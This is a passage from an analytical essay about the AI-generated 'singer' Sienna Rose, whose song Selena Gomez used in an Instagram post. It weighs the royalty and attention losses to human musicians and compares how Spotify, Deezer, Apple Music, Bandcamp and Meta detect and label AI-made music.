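Many human singers would fail this standard too. A singer with a first album, no press coverage and a clumsy biography looks a lot like Rose did in January, and has the most to gain from a celebrity's post. LaineyGossip expressed sympathy for musicians "hoping for a reshare from someone like Selena Gomez". Those musicians would be the first to suffer if celebrities avoided every singer whose history they couldn't trace.

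### What human musicians lost

Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay royalties *pro rata*, so an artist's share of the royalties matches their share of all plays. The total depends mainly on subscriptions and advertising, and it doesn't grow when people play more songs.

If a service has £1,000 to pay out for 1,000 plays, all of human musicians, each play earns £1. If an AI act then adds ten plays, the same £1,000 is split across 1,010 plays, at about 99p each. The AI act receives about £10 and the human musicians about £990.

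In the example, the human musicians lost £10 even though all ten plays were extra. So a defender of Gomez can't show that nobody lost anything just by arguing that followers who looked up Rose wouldn't otherwise have been playing human musicians at that moment. The defender would have to show that Rose brought in new subscribers or advertising, which is unlikely.

A better defense is that the amount was tiny. Even a loss of £700, the earlier estimate of what Gomez's followers might have earned for Rose, would have been spread across all the other artists on the service. AI music as a whole also has few real listeners. Deezer's October announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), puts AI music at 1 to 3% of plays on its service and reports that up to 85% of those plays in 2025 were fraudulent. At that peak rate of fraud, genuine listening to AI music would have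 made up about 0.15 to 0.45% of all plays. In April 2026, Oliver Schusser, who runs Apple Music, put AI music below 0.5% of usage on his service, according to The Next Web's *Apple Music will label AI songs*.

Fraud can cost musicians far more than one Instagram post can. Time's *AI Slop Is Threatening Musicians. Can Tech Companies Stem the Tide?* (2026) describes a North Carolina man who generated hundreds of thousands of AI songs, had bots play them billions of times, and pleaded guilty to fraud in March. Gomez's post had only the use of AI-generated music in common with that scheme.

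The loss of attention is harder to measure but was probably more important. Gomez's post had room for one song, and for a day or two the credit went to an act with no singer. Time quotes a critic named Ormella, who similarly complains that AI songs take playlist spots that would otherwise go to real artists.

It's far from certain that Gomez's post would otherwise have featured a struggling human singer. She might have used a famous song, giving the attention to somebody who hardly needed it. But whoever picked "Where Your Warmth Begins" was evidently willing to use a singer little known outside Spotify. Many human soul singers fit that description, and one of them could have benefited.

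The argument therefore supports about as much criticism as The A.V. Club made. Gomez, or whoever ran her account, could have been slightly more careful, but the harm was small, checking wouldn't have settled whether Rose was AI, and the song was gone within about two days. If Gomez knew that Rose was AI, she can't be excused on the grounds that checking wouldn't have helped, but the harm to other musicians was still small.

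### What Spotify could have done

Spotify could have found out that Sienna Rose was AI much more easily than Gomez could. It had the date of every upload, the older albums with different faces on them, and a record of how listeners reached the songs. Technology for detecting AI music was also available. Deezer had been tagging AI music since June 2025, and Schusser told Billboard in April 2026 that Apple had built a system that could identify which AI model had made a track.

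Spotify chose to rely on artists and labels to disclose their use of AI. Under the plan it announced in September 2025, they can report whether AI produced a song's vocals or instruments, or helped with the production. Spotify shows what they report in the song's credits, and shows no notice if they report nothing. The information comes with the recording, in a standard format that distributors already use for songwriters' and producers' names.

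This works well for musicians who want to be open about using AI but poorly for an act that depends on passing as human. By July 2026, 404 Media's reporter had looked at dozens of tracks and found no disclosures. Spotify said the next month that it was receiving tens of thousands of AI credits a day. Both reports can be accurate, because the reporter was investigating suspected AI acts, which have the least reason to disclose their use of AI.

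Deezer keeps fully AI-generated tracks out of its editorial playlists and automatic recommendations, without waiting for anyone to disclose that they used AI. Listeners can still search for Rose. This approach would have addressed Price's and McDonald's complaint without deleting any tracks.

Bandcamp went further on January 13, the day after Gomez's post. It banned music that AI had generated wholly or in substantial part, and reserved the right to remove music on suspicion alone. Stereogum said the news "sparked a bit of hope". The ban is a clear promise to buyers, but a human musician wrongly suspected of using AI would lose a place to sell music, whereas a wrong tag would have meant fewer listeners.

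That week, people in Sweden were also arguing about a song, "Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I know, you're not mine"), by an artist called Jacub. It had reached number one on Spotify's Swedish chart before journalists discovered, as the BBC reported, that Jacub didn't exist. The record-industry body behind Sweden's official chart barred the song from that chart under a rule against mainly AI-generated music, though people could still play it. The team behind Jacub protested that experienced songwriters had made the song and had used AI as a tool. Billboard, by contrast, had let Breaking Rust and Xania Monet onto its charts, and Spotify's Viral 50 had no rule that kept Rose off.

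### The platforms' defense

Spotify can fairly say that screening music at this scale is difficult. In November 2025, Deezer was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about a third of its new music. By October 2026, according to Wendel, it was receiving nearly 90,000, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Since launching its detector, Deezer had kept more than 42 million tracks out of its recommendations and tagged over 14 million albums.

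Services therefore have to rely mostly on software to detect AI music, and it makes mistakes. In the published test of Deezer's method on commercial generators, the method wrongly flagged 0.03% of human recordings. If a service also receives 90,000 human tracks a day, the same error rate would wrongly flag 27 of them daily, or nearly 10,000 a year. The tool Deezer actually uses may have a higher or lower error rate.

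But a service can start with the artists people actually hear, since there are far fewer of them than uploads. It can have a person review the detector's findings and let the artists appeal. Rose had millions of listeners and three songs on one of Spotify's own charts, so she would have been among the first artists reviewed under any sensible system. Spotify adopted much of this approach in August 2026, when it said it would start with artists whose audiences passed a certain size. Neither the scale of the problem nor the risk of error explains why it had to wait until then.

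Spotify deserves more blame than Gomez for Rose's success with listeners who thought she was human. Gomez used one song once, while Spotify helped Rose find an audience over several months and had the information and means to look into her.

### What listeners see in December 2026

In January, LaineyGossip's writer doubted that Spotify would ever provide a warning system. Spotify now has a partial one, an "AI Persona" badge that appears on an artist's profile, in search results and beside songs in playlists. Tapping the badge shows whether the artist volunteered the information or Spotify's reviewers made the decision. By 20 October, Spotify had put the badge on thousands of profiles and removed more than 50 million spam and slop tracks from its recommendations, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026).

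The figure of 75 million removed tracks may not be new, since Spotify gave the same number in September 2025 for the previous twelve months. In the October statement, Spotify also warned that AI detection has limitations and will get harder as the generators improve. Spotify combines detectors from several other companies with listener feedback and upload patterns.

The badge is about the performer's identity, so an entirely AI-generated song can still appear on Spotify without any notice. A real woman could upload songs from Suno to a profile with her own photograph, and she would get a badge only if Spotify decided that her public identity was artificial. She would choose whether to credit AI on the songs. The badge seems to be meant for profiles with realistic pictures like Rose's, but no report has said whether her profile has one.

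Spotify also marks real people with a "Verified by Spotify" badge. After a march against AI in London, some of the marchers met to discuss what the government should do. Morris reports that one proposal was similar to the badge, a "human-made" certificate for creative work, modeled on the organic label for food. Such a mark avoids accusing anyone, but it makes a new human singer without one look suspicious.

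Apple Music has promised a label for the song itself. In March 2026 it introduced tags that let record labels and distributors report the use of AI in a recording, composition, video or artwork. In August it made the tags compulsory wherever AI had created "a material portion" of the content, and said listeners would see a "Made With AI" label later in the year. As of early December, Apple isn't known to have launched the label. It didn't say in August what would happen to a distributor that failed to tag a song, or whether it would use its own detector to check.

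In the summer of 2026, a group led by the record-industry organizations RIAA and IFPI proposed a more precise labeling system. A song would be "AI-generated" if AI had produced its lead vocal or key instruments, or if the whole track came from a prompt, and "AI-assisted" if humans still performed the main parts. Rose's songs would almost certainly count as AI-generated. Apple's planned label doesn't separate the two categories, so a singer whose song has one substantial AI-made element could get the same label as Rose.

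These measures would have made little difference to someone choosing music inside Instagram, which doesn't show Spotify's badge or Apple's label. Meta, which owns Instagram, tells users that realistic AI audio may need an "AI info" label, and gives "a song created using AI-generated vocals" as an example. Read literally, that example could cover Gomez's post. But Meta doesn't say on its help page whether the rule applies to songs from Instagram's own library, and users who choose one usually can't tell how it was made.

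Meta's software might not have caught the song either. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the company began adding AI labels when it detected standard AI markers in images or when people disclosed that they were uploading AI-generated material. Instagram has also tested an optional "AI creator" label for whole accounts, according to Engadget's *Instagram is testing optional 'AI creator' labels*. That label might have suited the account that posted Rose's videos, but Gomez wouldn't have learned anything from it about a song in the music menu.

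An AI label would have been most useful to Gomez beside the song's title when she, or whoever made the post, was choosing the music. Instagram could show one there if distributors sent it the AI information that Apple now requires from them. Meta isn't known to have announced such a label.
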